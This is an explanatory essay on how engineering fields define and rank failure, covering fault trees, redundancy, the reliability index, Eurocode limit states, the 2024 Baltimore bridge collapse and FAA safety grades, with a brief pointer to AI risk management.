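# How civil engineering, aeronautics and nuclear technology define failure, and what that offers AI

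## What do engineers mean by failure?

In engineering, a part, machine or structure fails when it stops doing what its designers required of it. Civil engineers, aircraft designers and nuclear engineers build things that can kill many people at once, so they write down in advance which outcomes count as failure and rank them by their consequences. Designs must exclude the few worst outcomes or make them extremely rare.

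Practice in AI is much less settled. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They found that all five combine firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with estimates of how likely the other risks are, and they argue that developers and regulators of advanced AI should do the same. Whether that is possible depends on what the older fields do, and their methods are hard to follow without knowing their vocabulary.

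### The words for what goes wrong

A chemical plant might have a vessel that overheats unless water flows around it. An electric pump moves the water, and an identical pump is on standby. Either pump can keep the vessel cool on its own.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends defining success first and then defining failure as falling short of it. In its example, a cooling system with three pumps succeeds if two of them start and run for 12 hours, so it has failed if two pumps do not start or do not run that long. Anyone can check such a definition against events. For the vessel's cooling, success might mean that at least one pump delivers full flow within 30 seconds of the demand and maintains it for a day.

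It may seem gloomy to build an analysis around failure when one could build it around success, but NASA has a practical reason. People agree about failure more easily. Buyers may want an aircraft that flies high, fast and far with a heavy load, and they can argue for years over whether the finished compromise is a success. If it crashes, the argument is over. Failures are also fewer: analysts of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, covered the whole system by studying three unwanted events, all of them forms of accidental launch or ignition. The reasoning works best for clear-cut events, though, and NASA concedes that a valve which opens halfway is awkward to model. Nor does every failure look like a crash. In the JCSS's *Requirements*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, failure covers inadequate serviceability as well as inadequate strength, so a floor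 too springy to use has failed even if it will never collapse. (Structural engineers call each such boundary a limit state.)

Now suppose the running pump stops. The pump has failed if a bearing has seized, but not if an operator has switched off the wrong machine, since a better pump would have stopped too. NASA classes the operator's case as a fault but not a failure. A fault is any unwanted state at the wrong time, so every failure is a fault, but many faults involve no failure. NASA's example is a drawbridge that lifts at a bad moment because the attendant gave the command then, even though the mechanism worked perfectly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), makes a similar distinction. It defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". Mistakes by crews, mechanics and developers are "errors",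 which can cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

A failure mode is the way in which something fails. The pump may not start, may stop while running, or may turn without moving enough water. Each mode has a mechanism that causes it, such as corrosion or a worn bearing, and an effect, such as a warming vessel. The same event can be a mode, a mechanism or an effect, depending on which part of the system is being considered. "The pump does not start" is a failure mode to the pump's designer. To the designer of the whole cooling system it is one of several mechanisms that can stop the water, and to the maker of the pump's motor it is an effect.

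Hazard and harm are distinct from failure. Touzet and colleagues use "hazard" for the source of a risk and "harm" for the damage that results. The vessel's hot, pressurised contents are always a hazard, and a scalded worker is a harm. The pump's failure is a step from hazard towards harm, but the standby pump usually takes over and prevents the harm. Harm can also occur without any failed part, if the design or the operating instructions were wrong.

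### Working up from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, begins with components. The analyst takes one at a time, lists the ways in which it can fail, and works out what each would do to the system. For the running pump, a short version might look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible mechanism | Effect on the cooling | Does the standby pump help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start | Burnt-out motor | No flow from this pump | Yes, it starts instead |
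| Stops while running | Seized bearing | Flow drops for some seconds | Yes, after a short gap |
| Runs but moves too little water | Worn impeller | Vessel warms slowly | Only if an instrument measures the flow |

The failure in the third row is the most troublesome. If the standby pump starts only when the running pump stops turning, it will never start when the running pump keeps turning without pumping anything. For this failure mode, the plant's two pumps give no more protection than one.

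Distinguishing between failure modes can change a risk estimate by a factor of ten. In a NASA example, two amplifiers run in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An analyst who assumes that any amplifier failure brings down the system puts the chance of system failure at 2 in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier covers. Another 5% are short circuits, which do bring down the system. The remaining 5% are spread across 28 other modes, which the analyst treats as equally serious out of caution. Counting only the short circuits and these other modes lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

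FMEA considers faults one at a time, so it misses failures that arise from combinations of them. NASA also warns that the analysis is futile if it turns into filling in forms.

### Working down from the outcome

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, starting with the unwanted outcome, called the "top event". The analyst identifies its possible immediate causes, then the possible immediate causes of each of those, and continues down to parts for which failure data exist. The two main symbols are the OR gate, which joins causes when any one of them is enough, and the AND gate, which joins causes that must all occur.

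For the vessel, the top event is "no water reaches the vessel". An OR gate below it has three inputs: a blocked pipe, an empty tank, or no flow from either pump. The last input needs an AND gate, because it occurs only when both pumps are out. Each pump can be out because it is broken, someone left its valve shut, or it has no electricity.

Suppose that both pumps draw their electricity from one cable. The cable then appears under both pumps, and severing it is enough to satisfy the AND gate. An analyst who listed only the pumps' own failure modes would miss it. Analysts call the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event "minimal cut sets". The severed cable is a cut set of one, like the blocked pipe and the empty tank, and NASA treats such single failures as the weak links to repair first. Two broken pumps make a cut set of two, which is better, but because the pumps are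 identical, one manufacturing defect could disable both.

A fault tree is useful only if its top event, the failure to be explained, is defined correctly. NASA reports a surprising number of cases in which analysts defined it wrongly and so analysed the wrong problem. Even a small change in its wording produces a different tree. For example, if a pipe has a water source and two valves in a row, any one of three failures can stop the flow, but all three elements must fail before water flows when nobody wants it. The tree also contains only the faults that its analyst thought realistic. Analysts generally leave out the inappropriate things that people might do in an emergency, because the list has no obvious end.

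More than one industry uses these ideas. NASA's handbook updates the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for reactors.

### What a second pump buys

Redundancy means having more than one independent way to do a job. "Independent" is the important word, and the arithmetic shows why. Say that each pump fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both pumps fail together with probability

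0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 time in 10,000.

But some causes reach both pumps. NASA lists shared design flaws, repeated installation errors (valves fitted backwards, for instance, that nobody tested afterwards), maintenance mistakes, and harsh conditions such as vibration or moisture. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure and write β for the share of failures that have such a cause. With p for the chance that one pump fails, the chance of losing both is

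βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If β is 5%, that comes to 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 6 times in 10,000. When one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the pair is roughly six times as likely to fail as simple multiplication would suggest.

Adding a third identical pump hardly helps. Multiplying the three failure probabilities gives one in a million, but if the shared causes disable all three pumps, the true probability is still about 5 in 10,000. Halving β helps more. It lowers the original pair's probability of failing together to about 3.5 in 10,000, and adding a second cable might be enough to achieve it. In NASA's example, three components that each fail 1 time in 1,000 fail together once in a billion if they are independent. If just 1% of failures have a common cause, the figure becomes 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

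Standby equipment can also have latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a standby pump seizes on average once in 100 months. If staff test it monthly and repair any fault at once, it is broken for about half a month in every 100, or 0.5% of the time. If they test it once a year, it is broken about 6% of the time.

### Two ways to set a limit

Engineers can turn this into a requirement in two ways. A deterministic rule requires the designer to show that the system survives a named event. For the vessel, the rule might be that it stays below its maximum safe temperature with any one pump out of action. A probabilistic rule requires the designer to show that an outcome is rarer than a stated limit, which for the vessel might be that all cooling is lost on fewer than 1 in 5,000 demands.

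A design can pass one rule and fail the other. A single pump that fails once in 10,000 demands easily meets the numerical target, but the plant loses all cooling if that pump fails. The ordinary pair can still cool the plant if either pump fails, but with β at 5% it loses all cooling about once in 1,700 demands and misses the target.

Touzet and colleagues contrast deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Deterministic analysts choose a short list of severe but credible accidents, add unfavorable assumptions, and judge whether the design passes or fails. For a reactor, for example, they assume a sudden breach in the cooling system together with the worst single failure in the safety systems, and the emergency cooling must still protect the core. Probabilistic analysts try to list every credible accident sequence, sometimes thousands of them, and estimate each as realistically as they can.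 The deterministic method needs no failure statistics, but it offers little assurance about accidents that nobody listed. The probabilistic method covers far more accidents, but it depends on quantities like β that may be hard to estimate.

This is presumably why regulators want both. The 2022 draft of the FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* requires designers to assume that any single element can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and no such failure may be catastrophic. The test for catastrophic combinations of failures is probabilistic. They must be "extremely improbable", the rarest grade on a scale that aviation matches to severity. The final circular also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent, so the loss of two pumps that share a cable would count as one failure. Under FAA guidance, the numbers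 supplement engineering judgement and do not replace it.

### Layers, and how far to go

Redundancy repeats one protection, while defence in depth adds different ones, each of which should work if the one before it fails. Behind the vessel's pumps there could be an automatic shutdown, then a relief valve, a thick wall and finally an evacuation plan. Touzet and colleagues stress that the layers should be independent and diverse, ranging from physical barriers to human procedures. Diversity addresses the common-cause problem, since a bad batch of bearings can stop every pump on the site without affecting a wall. A flood might still reach several layers at once, so multiplying their failure probabilities together without checking that they are independent repeats the two-pump mistake on a larger scale. Structural engineers have a related idea called robustness. Under the JCSS code, a fire, an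 impact or a human error must not cause damage out of proportion to the original event.

One standard for enough protection is to meet the limit. British safety law, among other regimes, requires operators to go further and reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This is weaker than reducing risk as far as possible, because the operator may stop once the next measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. On the figures above, an operator would find it hard to refuse a cheap second cable that halves the shared causes, but could make a decent case against the third pump. That case would be weaker if a burst vessel could poison a town. ALARP therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what preventing a harm is worth, and an operator who dislikes spending money can dispute that judgement.

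Before using any of these methods, engineers in each field have to establish what outcome they want to avoid, how bad it would be and how rare it must be. These requirements resemble a standard definition of risk that Touzet and colleagues take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The definition includes how likely an outcome is, but engineers also need to know how likely it is allowed to be. They can estimate how often two pumps will fail together, but someone has to decide how often is acceptable, because testing the pumps can't determine that.

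## When has a bridge failed?

Structural engineers need several definitions of failure for the same bridge, because some failures matter much more than others. A bridge may collapse, or it may stand for a century but bounce so much that pedestrians avoid it. If engineers held both outcomes to the same standard, they would either spend far too much money on preventing bounce or accept far too many collapses.

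### Collapse and nuisance

Engineers usually divide limit states into two groups, "ultimate" and "serviceability". CEN's *Eurocode* (2020) is a draft revision, from the European Committee for Standardization, of the standard on which Europe's other structural design codes are based. It counts a limit state as ultimate if it concerns people's safety or an unacceptable economic or environmental loss. A bridge can reach an ultimate limit state when its parts rupture, buckle or deform too far, or when the whole structure loses its balance and tips or lifts off its supports. It can also fail through fatigue, in which repeated loading lengthens a crack until the steel breaks under a load it has carried many times before. Vibration can also cause an ultimate failure, as it did at the Tacoma Narrows bridge in 1940, and so can the ground giving way under a sound structure.

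A structure can reach an ultimate limit state without falling down. Some structures stretch and sag a long way before they break, so nobody can say exactly when they collapse. CEN therefore lets designers treat an earlier state as the failure, which errs on the side of safety.

Serviceability limit states concern normal use, comfort and appearance. CEN uses "appearance" to mean large deflections and extensive cracking rather than aesthetics. Some of these failures are reversible, such as a footbridge's swaying under a crowd, which stops when the crowd leaves. Others, such as a permanent sag in a deck, need repair.

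Engineers tolerate serviceability failures far more readily than collapses because serviceability failures, by definition, don't kill or injure anyone. *Target Reliability*, another part of the JCSS model code, suggests limiting the probability of irreversible serviceability failures to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 a year, depending on how much it would cost to do better. For the collapse of an ordinary office building, the suggested limit is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is at least a thousand times lower. The JCSS suggests no general figure for reversible serviceability failures.

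Designers also have to choose the conditions under which they check each limit. CEN's list covers everyday use, temporary states such as construction, repeated loading, earthquakes, and accidents such as fire, explosion or impact. The chosen conditions should include everything designers can reasonably foresee. This is hard to achieve for a structure that may outlast its designers, and the Baltimore bridge described below did not meet this requirement.

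### Strength against load

Suppose a steel hanger holds up part of a bridge deck. It breaks if the load on it ever exceeds its strength, and the designer knows neither quantity exactly. Hangers of this type can carry 1,500 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 150, because steel varies from batch to batch. The heaviest load on the hanger in the bridge's lifetime averages 800 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 120.

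On average, then, the hanger has 700 kilonewtons to spare. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of that margin is

√(150² + 120²) = 192.

Dividing 700 by 192 gives 3.64, so the hanger breaks only if the margin comes out 3.64 standard deviations worse than average. This number is the reliability index, β. If strength and load both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance of such bad luck is Φ(−3.64), or about 1.3 in 10,000, where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below x standard deviations from its mean. Engineers can also go the other way. Given a probability of failure Pf, calculated by whatever method, they define

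β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf).

Raising the hanger's average strength by 2%, to 1,530 kilonewtons, raises β to 3.80 and cuts the probability of failure by nearly half, to about 7 in 100,000. More uniform steel would reduce the risk even more. If the average stays at 1,500 but the standard deviation falls from 150 to 120, β is 4.12 and the probability is about 2 in 100,000.

These probabilities depend heavily on rare events, for which there are few observations. Suppose the load follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for the largest load in a long period, with the same average of 800 and standard deviation of 120. Very heavy loads are more likely than under the normal curve, and the original hanger's probability of failure rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, more than eight times the first answer, even though the steel is the same. Two engineers can therefore compare their values of β only if they have made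 the same assumptions.

They also need to have used the same period. An annual β of 4.2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 a year. If the years were independent, that would add up to roughly 7 in 10,000 over 50 years, a β of 3.2. But a hanger that was strong enough last year is probably strong enough this year, so the true 50-year probability is somewhat lower.

### Factors for everyday use

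Most designers use partial factors, which are margins a code committee has worked out in advance, instead of calculating β for each hanger. Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, describe these factors and the more advanced probabilistic methods as two ways of dealing with the same uncertainties.

The designer of the hanger starts with cautious values for strength and load, called "characteristic" values. The characteristic strength might be the one that 95% of such hangers exceed, which is 1,283 kilonewtons for the stronger version. The characteristic load might be the one exceeded in only 5% of lifetimes, which is 997 kilonewtons. The designer then divides the strength by one factor, multiplies the load by another, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

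If the committee wants a β of 3.8, suitable factors for this hanger are about 1.18 for strength and 1.09 for load. They come from the likeliest way for it to break, which is for an unusually weak hanger and an unusually heavy load to meet at about 1,085 kilonewtons. Here is the check for both versions:

| Average strength | Characteristic strength ÷ 1.18 | Characteristic load × 1.09 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
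| 1,530 | 1,087 | 1,087 | Just passes |
| 1,500 | 1,062 | 1,087 | Fails |

The designer has rejected the weaker hanger with one division and one multiplication, without having to calculate a probability. This method is somewhat imprecise because a committee chooses factors for a whole range of structures at once, so some designs that only just pass will be safer than the target and others less safe. Under the CEN draft, designers may calculate the probabilities directly instead if the authorities require it or the parties to a project agree.

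Neither method protects against gross human error. If somebody orders a hanger of half the intended thickness, a factor of 1.18 won't make up the difference. CEN makes no allowance for such errors in its factors and relies on checking and inspection to catch them. The JCSS likewise excludes errors, ignorance and non-structural causes from its targets. A β of 3.8 therefore applies only to a hanger that is designed and built correctly, and is not a forecast that 7 hangers in 100,000 will break.

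### Who gets the stronger bridge

A barn and a hospital should not have the same target β. The CEN draft sorts structures into five consequence classes, CC0 to CC4, based on harm to people or on economic, social and environmental damage, whichever is more severe. The class can alter the target β, the design factors, the amount of checking and the measures against progressive collapse. Each country can set its own minimum reliability. CEN also wants designers to consider the expense of reducing the risk, how the structure would fail, and "public aversion to failure". The Eurocodes' rules do not fully cover CC4 structures, whose failure would have extreme consequences, so these may need additional rules.

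The JCSS makes the role of money explicit. Its table sets consequences against the relative cost of making the structure safer, and gives these tentative targets for ultimate limit states over one year:

| Cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000 (β 3.1) | 1 in 2,000 (β 3.3) | 1 in 10,000 (β 3.7) |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 (β 3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (β 4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (β 4.4) |
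| Low | 1 in 100,000 (β 4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (β 4.4) | 1 in 1,000,000 (β 4.7) |

The consequence columns are based on the cost of building plus the cost of failure, divided by the cost of building. A bridge that costs $200 million to build and would cause $1.2 billion of damage if it collapsed has a ratio of 7, which puts it in the last column with hospitals and high-rise buildings. Silos and masts have ratios below 2. If the ratio exceeds 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, the JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may conclude that the structure should not be built.

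In the table, a hospital that is expensive to make safer has the same target as a silo that costs a normal amount to make safer. This follows from asking what each extra unit of spending would achieve, though the JCSS admits that this reasoning becomes controversial once lives are the main loss (a later section takes up how such limits are justified). The JCSS also lowers the target in two cases that matter for old bridges. Strengthening an existing structure usually costs more than designing a new one to be stronger, so its target should usually be lower. Where the loads are extremely uncertain, as in many accidents and earthquakes, high reliability can be prohibitively expensive, so a lower target applies there too.

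### Damage out of proportion

Calculations of this kind cover only the loads that someone has anticipated. On May 16, 1968, a gas explosion in a flat on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey tower in east London, pushed out a wall panel that supported the floors above. Those floors fell and their weight brought down the ones below, destroying a whole corner of the building. Four people died. Engineers were alarmed that an explosion in one kitchen had caused damage many storeys away.

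Britain changed its building regulations as a result, and robustness is now a common principle in design codes. The CEN draft gives progressive collapse, which happened at Ronan Point, as its example of disproportionate damage. A designer can test for robustness by deleting a column or wall panel from the drawings and checking whether the rest of the structure can span the gap. The test is attractive mainly because it doesn't require estimating how often gas explosions happen. The deterministic rule for the vessel's pumps likewise needs no estimate of how often the initial fault occurs.

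Robustness is a less strict requirement than that rule, though. CEN says that a structure *should* be robust, and expects ordinary design under the Eurocodes to make most structures robust enough. Extra measures apply when an authority specifies them or the parties to a project agree on them.

Many large American bridges would not pass the deletion test. *Major US bridges could be vulnerable to ship collisions* (Tolan, Chapman and colleagues, 2024), a CNN review of more than a dozen such bridges, found that most contain "fracture critical" members, any one of which could bring down the entire structure if it failed. US rules allow these members but require inspectors to examine them from within arm's reach. Inspection makes it less likely that a crack will go unnoticed, but it doesn't keep the bridge standing if the member fails. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007, had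 fracture critical members.

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which a container ship brought down in March 2024, also had non-redundant steel members. Matthew Yarnold, an engineer at Auburn University, told Tolan and colleagues that the bridge would probably have fallen even with redundant steel, because the ship had knocked out an entire pier. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, ruled out the non-redundant members as a factor.

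### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

The ship was the 984-foot *Dali*. A misplaced label sleeve had kept one of its wires from going fully into its terminal, and when the wire lost contact, much of the ship lost power. The main engine then shut down automatically, as its makers had configured it to do when the cooling water lost pressure. The crew restored power in 58 seconds but could not effectively steer without the engine, and a second blackout followed. At about 1:29 a.m. on March 26, the *Dali* hit Pier 17, one of the two supporting the central span. Pilots and police had stopped the traffic, but nobody had warned the eight people working on the bridge, and six of them died.

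Better wiring would have prevented this collision, but not most others. NTSB investigators reviewed Coast Guard records from 2002 to 2023 and found that most bridge strikes did not involve a loss of power, propulsion or steering. Pilots also make mistakes, and storms push ships off course. The investigators therefore argue that bridges themselves need protection from ships, whatever the cause of a collision.

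The designers of the Key Bridge considered ship collisions, although the national specifications of their day did not mention them. When the bridge opened in 1977, it had fenders of crushable concrete and timber around the two main piers, and four "dolphins", round structures in the water that can stop or deflect a stray vessel. In 1980 a 390-foot container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and its replacement followed the original design.

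Ships then outgrew it. The *Dali* displaced about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*, and it did not hit the dolphins. Baltimore's harbour safety committee, whose members included the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, began discussing larger ships and vulnerable structures in 2006. The subject appeared in its minutes for several years, but no action followed. Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and again in 2023, with its pier protection in place and working. They were presumably right, since their job was to look for deterioration and the bridge had not deteriorated much.

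There was already a way to measure that change. In May 1980 a bulk carrier had brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, and the NTSB's recommendations after that disaster led to a design guide, which the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published in 1991 and revised in 2009. The guide contains a formula for the annual frequency of collapse. FHWA's *NTSB Francis Scott Key Bridge Investigation Urgent Recommendations*, a set of slides from the Federal Highway Administration, explains each part:

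AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships a year. PA is the chance that a ship strays. Its standard starting figure is 0.6 in 10,000 passages, which engineers correct for bends, currents and traffic. Ocean-going ships passed under the Key Bridge 3,775 times in 2023, so the expected rate before corrections is one stray ship every four or five years. PG is the chance that a stray ship hits a pier. PC is the chance that the pier then collapses, and PF reduces the total where dolphins, fenders or shallow water protect the pier. Engineers do this calculation for each pier, ship class and direction of travel, then add up the results.

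PC is the term that increases with ship size. If a pier can resist half of a ship's force, the formula gives a chance of collapse of about 5.6%, presumably because few ships strike squarely and at full speed. If the pier can resist only a twentieth of the force, the chance is 55%. A tenfold increase in force therefore makes collapse about ten times as likely for a pier of the same strength.

AASHTO limits the expected frequency of collapse to 0.0001 a year, or 1 collapse in 10,000 years, for "critical or essential" bridges, which should keep working after an impact. For "typical" bridges, the limit is 1 in 1,000 years. The owner decides which limit applies, based on factors such as detours, military routes and access to hospitals.

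The Key Bridge was in the critical class. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) uses recent traffic to do the calculation that the bridge's owner had not done. The two main piers each contributed about 0.0014 to the expected number of collapses a year, and the two piers next to them contributed almost nothing. The total of 0.0029 a year, or one collapse in about 340 years, was 29 times the limit for that class.

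By the standard for a new bridge of its importance, the Key Bridge had failed before the *Dali* left its berth. One collapse can't show that the estimated rate of 0.0029 a year was accurate, but the rate was so far above the limit for critical bridges that its accuracy hardly matters. Over 50 years, it amounts to about a 1 in 7 chance of losing the bridge, compared with 1 in 200 at the limit. The rate also exceeds the limit for typical bridges and even the most lenient entry in the JCSS table, 1 in 1,000 a year, which applies when failure would have minor consequences and safety measures are expensive.

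Nobody was required to find this out. Bridges built to the newer rules must meet the limit, but AASHTO only recommended the calculation for older ones, and the Federal Highway Administration can require assessments of existing bridges only for the traffic loads they can carry. An owner with other repairs to pay for might also have hesitated over the cost of protection. AASHTO's method for weighing such spending multiplies the annual frequency of collapse by the cost of a collapse. If losing a bridge would cost $1 billion, reducing the frequency from 0.0029 to the limit is worth about $2.8 million a year, which justifies some protection but not unlimited spending. The losses in Baltimore probably ran to several billion dollars, so the case for protection was stronger there. However, engineers disagree about whether any barrier could have stopped a direct hit by a ship of that size.

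### The bridges still standing

The NTSB then looked for other bridges in the same position. Federal and state officials identified 176 that cross waterways used by ocean-going ships, and investigators added those of the Army Corps of Engineers. They kept the bridges that dated from before 1996, were high enough for large ships, had piers in the water and had such ships pass under them at least 100 times a year. This left 72 bridges, four of which had recent assessments and owners who were acting on them. The other 68, which belonged to 30 owners, had an unknown risk of collapse. They included the Golden Gate Bridge and the replacement for the Sunshine Skyway.

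In March 2025 the NTSB urged all 30 owners to do the calculation and to draw up a plan for reducing the risk to any bridge above the limit. By that November, 27 respondents, some replying for others, had sent answers covering every bridge. Thirteen had finished the calculation. Eight of these reported results below the limit, including Florida for the new Skyway, and five, including Maryland, had at least one bridge above it. The other 14 had begun the work or were hiring consultants. Within days of the collapse, engineers had told Tolan and colleagues that Maryland's Chesapeake Bay Bridge, 20 miles down the same shipping route, looked vulnerable. A consultant has since found both of its spans above the limit.

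The owner of the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan was still at the hiring stage in November, but the result is now in. WXYZ's *Mackinac Bridge falls below threshold of collapse risk from vessel collision* reports a calculated frequency of 0.000097 a year, which is about a thirtieth of Baltimore's and just under the limit of 0.0001. The bridge's review describes this as "comfortably within" the threshold, but the margin is only 3%. Because the frequency rises in proportion to the number of ships, about 3% more traffic of the same kind would take the bridge over the limit. Nobody can know the chance of a ship straying off course with 3% accuracy, so a result this close is better read as "near the limit" than as a pass.

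Government action on the ships and channels has been slower. On September 4, 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of an inquiry into the risks that larger vessels pose at 11 ports (*Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act*, 2026). A ship hitting a bridge was the most feared disaster at eight of them, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* (2026), and the inquiry recommended more tugs, more simulator training and better pier protection at older bridges. The Coast Guard is taking comments until the end of February 2027, gCaptain reports, and its commandant will then decide what to do.

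Baltimore should have a new bridge by the end of 2030. It is costing far more than planned, partly because the first estimate did not include the full extent of the pier protection. Each of the new fenders around the piers will be larger than a football field.

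## How does aviation rank the failures of an aircraft?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must assess every serious failure of the aircraft's systems, whereas nobody had to calculate the Key Bridge's risk of collapse while it was standing. In the United States, the current requirements come from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on September 26, 2024. It closely follows European rules already in force, and much of it put into law what manufacturers were doing anyway.

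The rule ranks failure conditions rather than failures. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever the cause. Reverse thrust in mid-flight is a failure condition that a broken lock, a short circuit or a mechanic's mistake might produce. Manufacturers therefore start with the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or worked incorrectly at each stage of a flight. Losing the wheel brakes, for example, matters far more on a short, wet runway than at cruising height.

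### Grades of harm

The rule defines three grades of failure condition, and FAA guidance adds a "minor" grade below them:

| Failure condition | Effect | How likely it may be | Guidance figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | No calculation needed |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) or less |
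| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) or less |

The rule itself states these limits in words, which it defines by how often a condition may occur in a fleet. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. Nobody expects an extremely improbable condition to occur in the life of the whole fleet, and at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of occurrences is 0.06. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the fleet's life, and at 10⁻⁷ the expected number is 6. A remote condition may occur "several times"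 among a number of aircraft, but at 10⁻⁵ the expected number is 600, far more than "several" usually means. The FAA treats its figures as orders of magnitude because data on how often components fail are too imprecise for anything finer.

The grade also depends on how the pilots respond to the failure. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully put a probability on crew error. If pilots would recognise the warning and the response would not overload them, the manufacturer may assume they will respond correctly. This assumption proved badly wrong on the 737 MAX, as a later section explains.

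A failure that kills two people and one that kills 400 are both catastrophic, the top grade, so the same limit applies to how often each may happen. A bridge's target, by contrast, depends on how much damage its collapse would do. Under the US definition, a failure that kills one passenger can count as hazardous instead, so it may happen a hundred times as often as one that kills several. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would conflict with its own past findings, industry practice and Europe's definition. These are reasons for keeping regulators' rules consistent, but they don't explain why a single death should have a looser limit.

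The FAA's draft guidance was stricter than the final version, with a note that a "small number" of deaths meant one. The FAA removed the note after Airbus, Boeing and others called it too restrictive. The agency said that manufacturers often cannot tell whether a failure would kill one person or several, and that they have traditionally set the limit according to the size of the aircraft and the fleet. Some manufacturers also wanted to count only the aircraft's occupants, but the FAA kept the word "persons", which includes a mechanic standing next to a thrust reverser when it moves.

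### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's 2022 draft guidance traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and concluded that a new aircraft's catastrophic system failures, taken together, should occur less than once in 10 million flight hours.

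Adding up every such hazard proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Only the first number came from the accident record. The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes combined did in the 1960s. Even with 100 such conditions, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would lose about six aircraft to system failures.

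The FAA responds that real designs do much better than the limit because a proper safety assessment makes cautious assumptions throughout. It does not regard the figures as goals for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. Even with a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹, a failure condition does not count as extremely improbable if experience indicates that it can occur.

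### The ban on single failures

Besides meeting the probability limits, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophe. Regulators accidentally left this requirement out of the general rule in 1970 and restored it in the 2024 rule. Manufacturers followed it throughout, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance for most of that period, included it.

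The ban may seem redundant, because if a part fails only once in a billion hours, any catastrophe its failure causes is already as rare as the rule requires. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator made a similar argument about a neighbouring provision covering systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. They wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing wanted to keep them in.

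The FAA kept them in, partly for consistency with its other rules and partly because it does not trust the calculation, since nobody can reliably estimate such a low failure rate for one part. If two parts have to fail, engineers can measure the figures for each. For example, one part might fail once in 100,000 hours, and the other might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of action at the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The ban therefore forces manufacturers to rely on numbers that somebody can check, although they must still show that the failures are independent.

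The FAA's draft guidance allows exceptions that don't depend on calculation. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen. A failure can also qualify for an exception if it leads to catastrophe only under conditions that are extremely remote. For example, a cargo hold may have only one fire-protection system, because its failure is harmless unless there is also a fire. That system should still meet the standard for major failure conditions.

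### Failures that nobody notices

Requiring two failures for a catastrophe is less reassuring if one of them may have gone unnoticed for months. In May 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The FAA uses the accident as its example of a catastrophe caused by a latent failure combined with an active one. The remedy was a third lock on the reverser, so that it would take three failures for the reverser to deploy in flight.

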